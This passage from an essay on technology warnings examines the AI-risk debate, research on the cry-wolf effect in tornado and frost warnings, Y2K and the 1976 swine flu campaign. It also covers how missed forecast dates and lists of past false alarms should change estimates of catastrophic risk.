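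Vinge also said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The second slump had evidently not persuaded him that such intelligence was far off. He was extrapolating from improvements in computer hardware, which had continued while AI companies failed.

People discussed these ideas on internet mailing lists that also drew enthusiasts for nanotechnology and life extension. In May 2000, at a meeting hosted by the Foresight Institute, the entrepreneurs Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel talked to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a 20-year-old writer, about starting an organisation. The Singularity Institute opened that summer. It first aimed to bring about superhuman AI sooner, but within a few years Yudkowsky came to see the danger of such AI as the main problem.

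The move let people keep making the argument and develop it in detail. It also left the warning with advocates whom scientists could easily dismiss, as chemists had dismissed Drexler. Of the 65 published forecasts of human-level AI that Muehlhauser sorted, 18 came from this close-knit group, so the collection is a poor guide to what researchers in general believed.

### The 2009 panel

In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main American society for AI researchers, set up a panel to consider the "myths and potential realities" of public anxieties about AI. Eric Horvitz, then the association's president, and Bart Selman of Cornell University chaired the panel. It met in February 2009 at Asilomar, which it chose partly because the 1975 meeting on recombinant DNA was held there.

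Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the panel's members were sceptical of an intelligence explosion and of a large-scale loss of control. They suggested telling the public about the "low likelihood" of such outcomes and redirecting attention to nearer problems, such as privacy and criminals' use of AI.

The two chairs also explained the limits of the 1975 comparison. The biologists had faced urgent decisions about a technique that had just begun to work, while AI researchers openly called their own field's progress "somewhat disappointing". The slow pace explains why the panel felt no urgency, but it does not show that Good's reasoning was wrong, and the chairs did not rebut it in their interim report. Some members wanted researchers to define an intelligence explosion more precisely and study how likely it was, even though the panel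 had already said the likelihood was low.

The panel's members did agree that research into understanding and verifying how complex systems behave was valuable for reducing unexpected outcomes. This was close to the concern Wiener raised in 1960, which never depended on superhuman intelligence.

In *Intelligence Explosion*, a later set of slides, Selman recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and that the panel had found them too alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines were at last beginning to see and hear. He credited this largely to neural networks, which many researchers had abandoned. Good had thought in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry. Selman's account suggests that researchers began to listen to a half-century-old argument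 because the technology had started to work.

Horvitz's own interest also grew. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) traced that long-term research programme to the panel.

### Overpopulation on Mars

The change was far from complete. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese technology company Baidu, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison became a common way to dismiss warnings about AI that decade. Stuart Russell, an AI textbook author, answered that a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

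Other critics were harsher. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, complained that these critics treated the debate itself as illegitimate, and cited an American think tank that had called Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking "fear-mongering luddites". Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, collected dozens of insults, including "alchemists" and "crypto-religious", and reported that senior researchers had contacted the people who wrote a paper on deliberately malevolent AI because they feared it would harm the field's funding. Smalley had feared the same about nanobots. Eden and Yampolskiy both wanted people to take the risk seriously, so their selections probably show the sceptics at their worst.

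Yampolskiy replied to the claim that superintelligence was too far away by arguing that safety methods might take even longer to develop. That is a sensible reason to start early, but it cannot show how much effort is worthwhile when nobody knows what the machines will be like.

The Mars comparison was a claim about timing, and it is now out of date. By the time AI shares fell in November 2026, AI systems had proved famous mathematical conjectures and were writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. People still direct that work, so it falls short of the process Good described, but machines do a growing share of the research that produces better machines. Since 2023, Ng has relied on a different objection, that he cannot see how AI would cause human extinction. That objection challenges the conditional claim, so faster progress does not answer it.

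## Whether false alarms cost warners their audience

Critics of AI warnings often cite earlier forecasts that failed, such as Good's dates, and some advocates worry that they lose listeners with each miss. Psychologists call this loss of response the cry-wolf effect. It concerns what listeners do after a miss, not what they ought to conclude from it. Researchers have measured it mostly with weather warnings, because these produce many false alarms.

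### Cancelled shocks

The effect is clearest in the laboratory. In *Cry Wolf*, Breznitz (1984) described experiments in which the experimenter told volunteers they would soon receive an electric shock, cancelled it, and later threatened them with another. Physical signs of fear, such as a faster heartbeat, were weaker the second time. Breznitz considered the effect strong and reliable, and went on to vary the timing of the warnings, the stated probability of the shock and whether people could protect themselves.

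These volunteers had only the experimenter's word to rely on, and the experimenter had just broken it. People who hear a storm siren can look at the sky, turn on the television or ask a neighbour. They may also act without fear, for example by going down to the cellar even when the siren no longer frightens them.

### Tornado warnings

An American tornado warning counts as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. The false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that are false alarms, has been about three in four nationally.

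Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 to compare parts of the United States with different false-alarm ratios. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher (a typical amount of variation between places), they estimated that a similar tornado would cause 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. Casualty counts have the advantage of not depending on anyone's memory. But Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether victims had ignored a warning, and places with many false alarms may be more dangerous for other reasons.

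Between 2008 and 2010, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned residents of counties that had had a tornado or a tornado warning, usually within the previous few weeks. They completed 804 interviews about 17 events and reported the results in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015). Nearly 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at only 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although the official false-alarm ratio in most of these areas was above 50%. A county's actual ratio did not predict how common its residents thought false alarms were.

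A county's false-alarm ratio did predict what residents had done. Each additional ten points on the ratio went with about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action, and about 39% lower odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing. Trainor and colleagues found no sign that residents had noticed the false alarms, which is odd because the usual explanation is that people notice them, lose trust and then stay put. Perhaps people learn from experience without being able to put a number on it, or the counties may differ in some way that the survey did not measure. Only 11% of the households the team tried to reach took part, and the researchers advised "significant caution".

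Four larger online surveys did not find the effect that Trainor found. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, questioned about 4,160 people in the southeastern United States in the summer of 2016 and matched their postcodes to official records. Respondents guessed that 39% of warnings were false alarms. The true average for their counties was about 87%, and a county's ratio did not predict whether respondents had acted on a warning. A ten-point difference in the ratio was associated with 3% to 6% higher odds of acting, which is indistinguishable from no effect. The surveys were large enough to detect an effect the size of Trainor's, so the two studies conflict.

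Lim and colleagues also found that people who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted. The most likely reason is that people who pay attention to warnings respond to them and also notice when they fail. After a false alarm, respondents mostly reported relief and gratitude, and no more anger than during the warning. Their predictions about their own behaviour are harder to use, because about 58% agreed that a false alarm would make them more likely to listen next time and 44% that it would make them more critical, so some must have agreed with both.

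### Sixty nights of salting roads

Experiments avoid the problem that counties differ. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, put students in charge of an imaginary town's winter roads. For each of 60 nights, they saw a temperature forecast and a computer's advice on whether to spread salt. Salting cost $1,000, and failing to salt on a freezing night cost $5,000, so it paid to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least one in five.

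The researchers changed how readily the computer advised salting, but every version had 18 freezing nights. A compliance score of 1.00 means that students followed the advice no more often than they would have agreed with it by chance, as estimated from a group who never saw it. The table draws on the fuller account by LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*.

| Computer advises salt when the chance of frost is at least | Nights with advice to salt | False alarms | Freezing nights missed | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
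|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

Trust rose as false alarms became rarer, as the fable would lead one to expect, but compliance did not rise to match. The computer that issued the fewest warnings avoided false alarms by giving no warning on 11 of the 18 freezing nights, and students followed its advice no better than chance. Reducing false alarms from 64% to 60% made no significant difference to trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. All of the false-alarm ratios in the experiment were high, so it cannot show what would happen if only one warning in ten were false.

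Half of the students who received advice also saw the probability of frost, and this helped much more. With the 20% threshold, the expected cost per night was about $1,050 for students with advice alone and $991 for those who also saw the probability. The best possible strategy cost $920, so showing the probability closed nearly half of the gap.

In an earlier experiment, LeClerc gave some students the less accurate forecasts first and the better ones later. Their trust did not recover when the forecasts improved. This is one of the more worrying results for anyone who opens with an exaggerated claim, although the students had only one session to change their minds.

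*False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) describes a similar online test with members of the British public. Participants spent points on protection against extreme seasons. They used a randomly assigned forecasting system for nine seasons, then everybody received accurate forecasts for the tenth. By design, about 57% of warnings in one group were false, against 28% in the group with accurate forecasts throughout. People who had seen more false alarms spent fewer points on protection when a warning came, but this cry-wolf effect was small compared with the effect of the forecast probability. People who had seen more missed disasters spent more, whether or not there was a warning.

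### Why the studies disagree

The studies measure different things. Breznitz measured fear, LeClerc and Joslyn measured trust and choices in a game, Trainor and Lim asked people to recall what they had done, and Simmons and Sutter counted deaths. A false alarm can reduce trust without changing behaviour much, particularly when the precaution takes little effort. Sheltering from a tornado may mean half an hour in a bathroom. Leaving home for a hurricane is far more disruptive, but according to the research LeClerc reviewed, most people who evacuate unnecessarily will evacuate again.

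Field studies also have trouble separating the effects of false alarms from those of geography. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues point out that forecast accuracy varies with where people live, and so do income, background risk and attitudes to danger. False alarm rates also varied little across the counties Lim studied, since about 30% of respondents lived where every tornado warning in five years had been false.

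People disagree about what a false alarm is. In Trainor's survey, 41% described it as a reasonable warning about something that then didn't happen, and 35% as a warning that should not have been given. Officials count both as the same failure, though a listener who thinks forecasters lied will presumably react differently from one who thinks the storm turned.

Overall, the evidence supports a modest effect. The experiments show that false alarms can reduce trust and, to a lesser extent, protective action, but the field studies leave it unclear how much this matters in real storms. None of the field studies found that people stopped responding to warnings altogether. Still, a resident of Carnation, a town in Washington state with a dam upstream, told Nautilus that after repeated false sirens she would now wait to find out whether the danger was real.

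American tornado forecasters have taken the risk of losing their audience seriously enough to warn less often. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported in 2017 that they had raised their threshold for issuing a warning. Their skill had not changed, so avoiding some false alarms meant missing more tornadoes.

### The year 2000 problem

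Weather services issue thousands of warnings, so warnings of a single large disaster are a closer comparison for nanotechnology and AI. One of the best known came from programmers, who warned that on 1 January 2000 computers might treat the new year as 1900, because software had for decades stored years as two digits to save memory. Predictions ranged from wrong bills to failures of power grids and banks, and the economist Ed Yardeni put the chance of a severe global recession at 70%. The US Commerce Department estimated that the country would spend about $100 billion on repairs.

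Very little went wrong when the year 2000 arrived. An American system for processing spy-satellite data failed temporarily. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated mothers' ages, so more than 150 pregnant women were wrongly told that they had a low risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. No power grid collapsed and no recession followed. The Senate committee that had followed the problem titled its final report "Crisis Averted", but many people concluded that the danger had never been real.

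A quiet New Year's Day fits both conclusions. If a warning leads people to remove a danger, they can see what the work cost but not the disaster it prevented, so the danger may as well have been imaginary. This is often called the prevention paradox, although the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose had used the term differently in 1981, to mean that a measure can greatly benefit a population while doing little for each person who takes part.

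Two kinds of evidence can help separate a successful warning from a false one. The first is what engineers found before the deadline. They corrected many programs that mishandled dates, and the British software engineer Martyn Thomas has argued on this basis that the Y2K danger was real. The second is what happened to those who did not prepare. The Australian economist John Quiggin pointed out that countries and small businesses that had done little had few serious problems, and he concluded that much of the spending was wasteful.

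Quiggin's comparison is good but imperfect, because countries that spent little often ran the same commercial software as everybody else, which the manufacturers had already corrected, and many relied less on computers. The most reasonable reading is that the repairs prevented many ordinary failures, the predictions of social collapse were wrong, and late, indiscriminate checking wasted a lot of money.

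Nobody seems to have measured confidence in computer experts before and after 1 January 2000, so the effect on trust is harder to establish. In 1998, about a third of Americans polled by Gallup expected major problems. By December 1999, fewer than one in ten did, as companies and officials reported that repairs were nearly finished. The quiet new year was therefore what most people had recently been told to expect. Yardeni, whose 70% estimate had been far too high, remained a widely quoted market forecaster.

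### The epidemic that stayed at Fort Dix

The American swine flu warning of 1976 was a false alarm in a stricter sense, because no one's actions can explain why the pandemic never came. In February a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of a flu virus that scientists thought was related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. Blood tests suggested that about 230 soldiers had caught it. On 24 March President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American, and Congress provided $135 million.

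The virus did not spread beyond the base. Vaccination began in October anyway, and more than 40 million people were vaccinated in about ten weeks. Doctors then noticed cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder that can cause paralysis, among people who had received the vaccine. Researchers later estimated the risk at roughly one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated. Officials suspended the campaign on 16 December, and the government eventually paid nearly $100 million in compensation.

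The officials who gave the warning quickly lost standing. Joseph Califano, the incoming health secretary, removed David Sencer, the director of the Center for Disease Control, and commissioned Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg to study what had gone wrong. They criticised the experts for overconfidence based on thin evidence, and the government for committing itself in a single decision to producing the vaccine and giving it to everybody. Advisers later recalled private estimates of the chance of a pandemic from about 2% to 20%, but the president did not receive a figure. The plan also had no date for officials to reconsider it, although the virus did not appear during the southern hemisphere's winter.

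The effect on public trust is harder to judge. In a Gallup poll that summer, 53% of Americans said they intended to have the injection. Far fewer did, but the poll came before the campaign's worst publicity. In the American National Election Studies, the share who trusted the federal government to do what is right most of the time fell from 53% in 1972 to 33% in 1976, during the years of Watergate and Vietnam, and then to 29% in 1978. The flu campaign can therefore account for only a small part of the decline.

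The damage seems to have fallen mainly on the people and the programme responsible, and much less on vaccination in general. In 1977 Califano's department started a campaign to immunise children against diseases such as measles and polio, and within a few years about 90% of schoolchildren were protected. Parents' trust was not the only reason, since many states were enforcing vaccination as a condition of attending school.

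### What softens the loss

Stating a probability is the way of warning with the best evidence behind it. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2017) tested forecasts in a game where players weighed the cost of precautions against possible losses, and found that probabilities persuaded people to take precautions more successfully than flat recommendations did. A flat recommendation implies a certainty that a false alarm contradicts, whereas a mild night doesn't contradict a forecast of a 20% chance of frost. Combining a probability with a recommendation captured most of the benefits of each.

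Explaining is less dependable, and it matters what the warner explains. Bolton and Katok found little evidence that describing how the risk figures had led to the advice could replace giving the figures. Explaining afterwards why a particular disaster did not happen may do more. Breznitz ran a set of experiments on restoring credibility this way, and research on driver warning systems, reviewed by LeClerc, links tolerance of false alarms to understanding what caused them. Tornado forecasters rarely get to explain their false alarms. According to Trainor and colleagues, there was no official way to tell the public that a warning had been a false alarm, or why.

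The evidence for admitting error early comes more from experience than from experiments. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises that openness from agencies can reduce scepticism about both a message and its source. Berg and Singer kept their standing after admitting that they had overestimated the danger of recombinant DNA, though their field's success also helped. In 1976 officials stopped the swine flu vaccinations soon after cases of paralysis emerged, but the campaign had continued for months after the original reason for it had weakened.

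### From storms to technologies

A tornado warning covers one area and proves right or wrong within the hour. The average respondent in Lim's surveys lived in a county that had received about 12 or 13 such warnings in five years, all from the same agency. Residents can learn from that experience how far to trust a siren, even if they cannot say what share of the warnings were false alarms.

Listeners hear too few warnings about new technologies to estimate how often such warnings are false alarms. A single warning may concern the whole world and take decades to resolve, and the next will probably come from different people about a different technology. Listeners may therefore judge the warners by their reputation, or by a famous failure in an unrelated field. The precautions can also be very expensive, and the companies and governments that pay for them have reasons to remember every false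 alarm.

The percentages from the tornado studies therefore cannot be used to predict how many people will stop listening to a warning about technology. The advice to state probabilities transfers better because it is not specific to weather. But the students in the salting experiment saw the outcomes of 60 forecasts, so they could tell that a stated 20% chance of frost was accurate. Someone who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe from a technology cannot offer that proof, so the audience has to decide whether to believe the number as well as the warning.

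## What a missed date shows about the danger

An estimate that a technology has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe is easier to judge when split into the chance that the capability ever arrives and the conditional risk, which is the chance of disaster if it does arrive. Multiplying the two gives the overall risk.

A missed date is direct evidence only about whether a technology will arrive. Suppose that in 2000 a reader of Joy's essay gave assemblers a 60% chance of existing by 2020, a 20% chance of arriving later and a 20% chance of never arriving, and thought their arrival would carry a 10% risk of disaster. The overall risk was then 80% × 10%, or 8%. Once 2020 had passed without assemblers, "later" and "never" were equally likely, so the chance of arrival fell to 50% and the overall risk to 5%. The risk if assemblers did arrive was still 10%, because nobody had built one to test whether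 they were dangerous.

The fall in the chance of arrival depends on how much probability the reader had put on the missed date. Someone who gave assemblers a 10% chance of arriving by 2020, a 70% chance later and a 20% chance of never arriving would lower the chance of arrival only from 80% to 78% after 2020 passed without them.

### How a miss can lower the conditional risk

Most people cannot check the chemistry or computer science behind a conditional claim, so they partly take it on trust. The person who predicted the date often also estimated the danger, so a wrong date is a reason to doubt the estimate too.

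Suppose a listener thinks some forecasters are equally likely to understand a technology or not. If they do, the technology had a 70% chance of arriving by their date and a 20% chance of causing disaster on arrival. If they don't, those chances were 20% and 5%. The listener's estimate of the chance of disaster on arrival is therefore the average of 20% and 5%, or 12.5%.

Then the date passes and nothing has arrived. That had a 30% chance of happening if the forecasters were reliable and an 80% chance if they were not. By Bayes' rule, the chance that they are reliable is now

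(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 27%.

The conditional risk becomes 27% of 20% plus 73% of 5%, or about 9.1%. The missed date lowered it by roughly a quarter, although it gave no direct information about the danger. Other starting numbers give very different results.

| Situation | Arrival by the date (reliable / unreliable) | Disaster on arrival (reliable / unreliable) | Trust before and after | Conditional risk before and after |
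|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 70% / 20% | 20% / 5% | 50% → 27% | 12.5% → 9.1% |
| Near-certain date | 95% / 20% | 20% / 5% | 50% → 6% | 12.5% → 5.9% |
| Cautious date | 30% / 20% | 20% / 5% | 50% → 47% | 12.5% → 12.0% |
| Forecasters already well trusted | 70% / 20% | 20% / 5% | 90% → 77% | 18.5% → 16.6% |
| Danger rests mostly on their theory | 70% / 20% | 50% / 1% | 50% → 27% | 25.5% → 14.4% |
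| Danger is the same either way | 70% / 20% | 20% / 20% | 50% → 27% | 20% → 20% |

The fall is large when the forecasters were very sure of the date, or when hardly anyone would believe in the danger without their theory. It disappears when the listener has equally good reasons to worry from other sources. In the original example, the conditional risk can never drop below 5%, however many dates pass, because the listener would put it at 5% even if the forecasters knew nothing special.

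Three misses in a row would reduce trust to about 5% and the conditional risk to 5.8% if the misses were independent, but they seldom are. A forecaster who underestimates one difficult step will keep missing for the same reason, so the second and third misses are weaker evidence than the first.

Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, applied this kind of reasoning to Yudkowsky, who by then was saying that AI with goals contrary to people's was almost certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel pointed out that around 1999 Yudkowsky had expected transformative nanotechnology "no later than 2010" and thought it would cause human extinction by default. In 2001 Yudkowsky had expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass people, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel concluded that readers should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than any other intelligent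 person's who had spent a long time on the subject. He did not conclude that the risk was small, and he noted that many other experts were also very concerned.

Garfinkel admitted that he had deliberately picked Yudkowsky's bad predictions and that a full survey would look better. Yudkowsky was only about 20 when he made the nanotechnology forecast, and he asks readers on his website to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. That weakens the two clearest examples. Garfinkel answered that the nanotechnology belief closely resembled the later one about AI, and that Yudkowsky's published accounts of his early mistakes did not discuss this kind of overconfidence.

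Garfinkel also criticised the argument itself. Early versions assumed that AI would improve extremely suddenly, and Garfinkel said many researchers in the field had since moved away from that premise. For readers who can follow it, this kind of objection is better evidence than a missed date because it bears on the conditional risk directly, rather than through the forecaster's character.

The same reasoning applies to sceptics. If a capability arrives long before a sceptic predicted, listeners have reason to doubt the sceptic's reassurances about its dangers too, at least where those reassurances were based on the same understanding of the technology.

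### Counting earlier false alarms

Some people judge a new warning by how earlier warnings turned out, whoever made them. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) puts fear of AI at the end of a series that includes nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, describes a "Tech Panic Cycle" in which fears rise, peak and fade as people get used to an invention. It advised policymakers to hold off on regulation aimed directly at generative AI.

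Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, from the eighteenth century, turns such a record into a number. If an event has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the chance that it happens in the next one is

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

Four of the technologies compared at the start drew catastrophic warnings: nanotechnology, recombinant DNA, synthetic biology and early AI. None caused a global disaster, so the rule gives a one in six chance (about 17%) that the next one will. With 50 such cases and no disaster, it gives one in 52 (about 2%). The estimate therefore depends on which cases are counted, even when nothing new is known about the technology itself.

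With few cases, the answer comes mostly from the rule's starting assumption that, before any trials, every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. With no cases, the rule gives a one in two chance of disaster. Four safe cases establish little, since the standard upper confidence limit on the disaster rate is still 53%. A true rate that high would produce four safe outcomes one time in twenty. For 50 safe cases the limit is about 6%, which would still be an alarming risk to take with civilisation.

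Laplace applied the rule of succession to the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, then added that anyone who understood why it rises should be far more confident. Knowledge of how a technology works can likewise justify a higher or lower estimate of its danger than a count of past cases would.

Even the four cases are doubtful evidence. The machines in the nanotechnology warning were never built, so the claim about what would happen if they were has not been tested. The warning about early AI is the same one people are now disputing, so counting it as a false alarm assumes the answer. Synthetic biology is still developing. That leaves recombinant DNA, and an estimate from one safe case gives a one in three chance of catastrophe in the next, a figure that depends too much on the starting assumption to be useful.

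Longer lists are usually longer because they mix different kinds of claims. Victorian doctors speculated that the jolting of trains damaged the brain and made passengers violent, but there is no sign that anyone credible expected railways to end civilisation. The fears in Palladium's list are closer in scale to catastrophic risk, but several are still unresolved, since nuclear weapons still exist and the planet is still warming.

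### How cases get onto the list

The Pessimists Archive collects newspaper clippings of past alarm about inventions that turned out well. The investor Marc Andreessen cited it in an essay arguing that AI will save the world. Andrew Ng, who made the Mars comparison, recommended it and wondered whether statements about human extinction would one day appear there. The archive is a good reminder that people have feared useful things, but it can't show how often fears come true because it selects cases in which they didn't.

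Scott Alexander argues on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that a past false alarm, such as the fear of coffee, is weak evidence that AI will be safe. Everyone already knew that at least one false alarm existed, so an example from somebody who went looking for one should change a listener's mind very little. People also worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol and the opioid OxyContin, so a critic would have to show that false alarms are more common than ignored dangers. Alexander admits that his own side argues the same way when it cites Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who dismissed atomic energy shortly before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction.

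His list of ignored dangers is also weak because it consists mostly of disasters, and a disaster that nobody warned about is not evidence that warnings come true.

The fear of coffee houses was also less foolish than it sounds. Rulers worried that they would breed revolution, and Alexander notes that meetings in them did contribute to revolutions in England and France. The blogger algon33, in *the doomers were right*, similarly disputes that people who feared earlier technologies were simply mistaken. These examples make past worriers look more reasonable, but they concern social change, not catastrophes that killed large numbers of people.

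In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, part of a 2013 report for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner systematically checked 88 cases that critics had called false alarms about health or the environment, and found four that qualified. A case counted only if a government had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that the risk was not real. The four were the 1976 swine flu campaign, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a blight of American maize. In about a third of the cases the danger was real, as with acid rain, and in another third scientists had not settled the question.

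The study's result depended partly on its definition of a false alarm. Hansen and Tickner excluded the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism because no government had acted on it, although most people would call it a false alarm. They placed mobile phones among the undecided cases, and in 2024 a review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link with brain cancer. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, had already objected to an earlier version of the study, arguing that it used questionable criteria and labelled many highly uncertain risks as real. The study is still good evidence that lists of false alarms are unreliable, but it gives no general rate of false alarms, because its 88 cases came from critics who were looking for them.

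Counting disasters also misses warnings that worked. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, the gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production and later agreed to end it, and the layer is slowly recovering. A count would still list this as a predicted catastrophe that didn't happen. The computer repairs made before the year 2000 raise the same problem, and it is also unclear how much of that danger was real.

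If a warning of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it. If 50 technologies each carried an independent 5% chance of wiping out humanity, there would be about an 8% chance that humanity survived them all. The survivors would look back on 50 technologies that had not caused extinction, just as they would if the risk had been zero.

Philosophers disagree about how much it matters that people can only observe outcomes they survive. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives a volley from fifty marksmen. The prisoner could not have observed any other result, but still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. On this view, survival is evidence of low risk.

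Looking at smaller catastrophes avoids the dispute because people survive to record them. A technology capable of causing human extinction would probably kill millions more often than it killed everyone, and historians would have noticed. The shortage of such events is reassuring about most older inventions, but less so about a technology that critics say will become dangerous only above some level of ability.

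### Nordmann's "if" and "then"

Defenders of a warning sometimes reply that the date never mattered, since the claim was only that disaster would be likely *if* the capability came. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann's *If and Then* (2007) describes how this reply can be abused. A speaker begins with a possible technology and ends with a consequence that demands immediate attention, dropping the "if" along the way. This treats the technology's arrival as certain. A technology with a 10% chance of arriving and a 20% chance of causing disaster if it arrives carries a 2% risk, but the audience is left thinking the risk is 20%.

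Nordmann wrote mainly about nanotechnology and improving human bodies, and he found the fault in promises as well as warnings. He cited the claim that if research might abolish ageing, anyone who questions it is complicit in murder. Soft Machines' *Against nanoethics*, a summary of his case written at the time, used molecular nanotechnology as its example.

His practical complaint was that ethical concern is "a scarce resource" and that people were wasting it on incredible futures. Surgeons were already using electrodes in the brain to treat tremor and severe depression, and the current could change patients' moods, but he thought remote visions of thought-reading machines overshadowed the ethical questions this raised. Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, again argued that attention to speculative futures left less for present problems. They also complained that no institution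 had much incentive to check predictions about nanotechnology or hold people to account for them.

Nordmann proposed that people stop asking what the future will bring and instead ask why they should accept a particular promise now. He added that people may be unable to build something even if it breaks no law of nature. This is close to Jones's objection to Drexler and is sound advice about the first factor.

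A small chance of a very large harm can justify some preparation, which may need to begin before the capability exists. But this argument works only if the people making it keep in mind that the chance is small, and Nordmann accused people of forgetting that. Armin Grunwald, a German specialist in technology assessment, took a middle position. He accepted speculation as a way of exploring the future, as long as people made clear what kind of knowledge it rested on, but he would not call it applied ethics.

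Nordmann's own examples show how hard it is to tell incredible futures from ones predicted too early. He criticised a workshop on brain implants for noting that communication speeds had risen from 2 to 40 bits a minute in four years and might, at a similar rate, match natural speech by 2020. In 2023 a team at Stanford reported an implant that let a paralysed woman communicate at 62 words a minute, less than half the speed of conversation. The workshop's date was wrong, but Nordmann had doubted that the trend led towards speech at all. He was right that such devices would not simply read thoughts, since this one decodes attempted movements of the mouth.

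Nordmann's criticism of AI forecasts has held up less well. In 2006 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that anyone who pictures 2050 without human-level AI is making a big assumption that could well be false. Nordmann compared this to the tactics of creationists, who demand that biologists prove evolution beyond doubt. But Bostrom had claimed only that nobody could rule out human-level AI by 2050, and progress in AI since then has made that claim harder to dismiss.

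Nordmann's test for scenarios holds up better than his examples. He thought a scenario reasonable to discuss if it supports research that somebody is currently funding. Grey goo failed that test in 2000 because nobody was paying to build foraging replicators. Warnings about highly capable AI pass it easily because the leading companies raise money to build such systems.

### Does a distant danger crowd out a present one?

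Nordmann's complaint about attention has become a common objection to AI safety advocates. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) calls it the Distraction Argument. According to this argument, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, and makes companies and politicians focus on the future. This distracts people from harms that AI is already doing, such as misinformation and biased decisions.

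Swoboda and colleagues found the links weak. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the growth in generative AI investment, which rose about eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, and more money could pay for work on both kinds of harm. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, so he is hardly neutral, but readers can check the reasoning.

In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich reported experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about catastrophic risks from AI made participants more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms. This is some direct evidence that such warnings don't distract the public from present harms. Nordmann was more concerned with the time of ethicists and officials, which is limited, while the public's capacity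 for worry may not be.

The history of nanotechnology partly supports him. Long-term dangers did dominate the congressional hearing of April 2003 at the expense of nanoparticles, but the neglect seems to have been brief. The ETC Group was already campaigning about particles by then, and within a few years regulators were discussing little else.

### Dates that keep moving

A critic who treats a missed date as a refutation is mistaken, but so is a warner who names a new date and remains exactly as confident as before. Good's date for an ultraintelligent machine moved in this way, from 1978 to around 1994.

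Under Laplace's rule, each decade that passes without a predicted capability should lower the estimated chance that it arrives in the next. Someone who knows nothing about the capability might start at one in two, then drop to one in three after one decade without it and one in six after four. Anyone who still says one in two after four decades must therefore rely on other evidence, such as progress on the steps that lead to the capability. That can be a good reason. Vinge, for example, relied on improvements in computer hardware.

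A warner who gives no date avoids the embarrassment of missing one, but listeners then can't use the timing to check the rest of the theory. A range of dates with probabilities is better. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that AI might surpass human intelligence in 5 to 20 years. Critics soon accused him of a false alarm, but his range extends to 2043.

Critics also count statements that contained no forecast as missed predictions. The open letter of March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems as a precaution, but it did not predict a catastrophe by any date.

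### What would count against a conditional claim

If a missed date does not refute the claim that a capability would cause harm once it arrived, defenders of the claim should be able to say what evidence would. The clearest evidence is that the capability arrives, people use it widely, and the harm does not follow. Millions of recombinant DNA experiments provided such evidence. When the danger is to everyone, though, getting this evidence means taking the risk.

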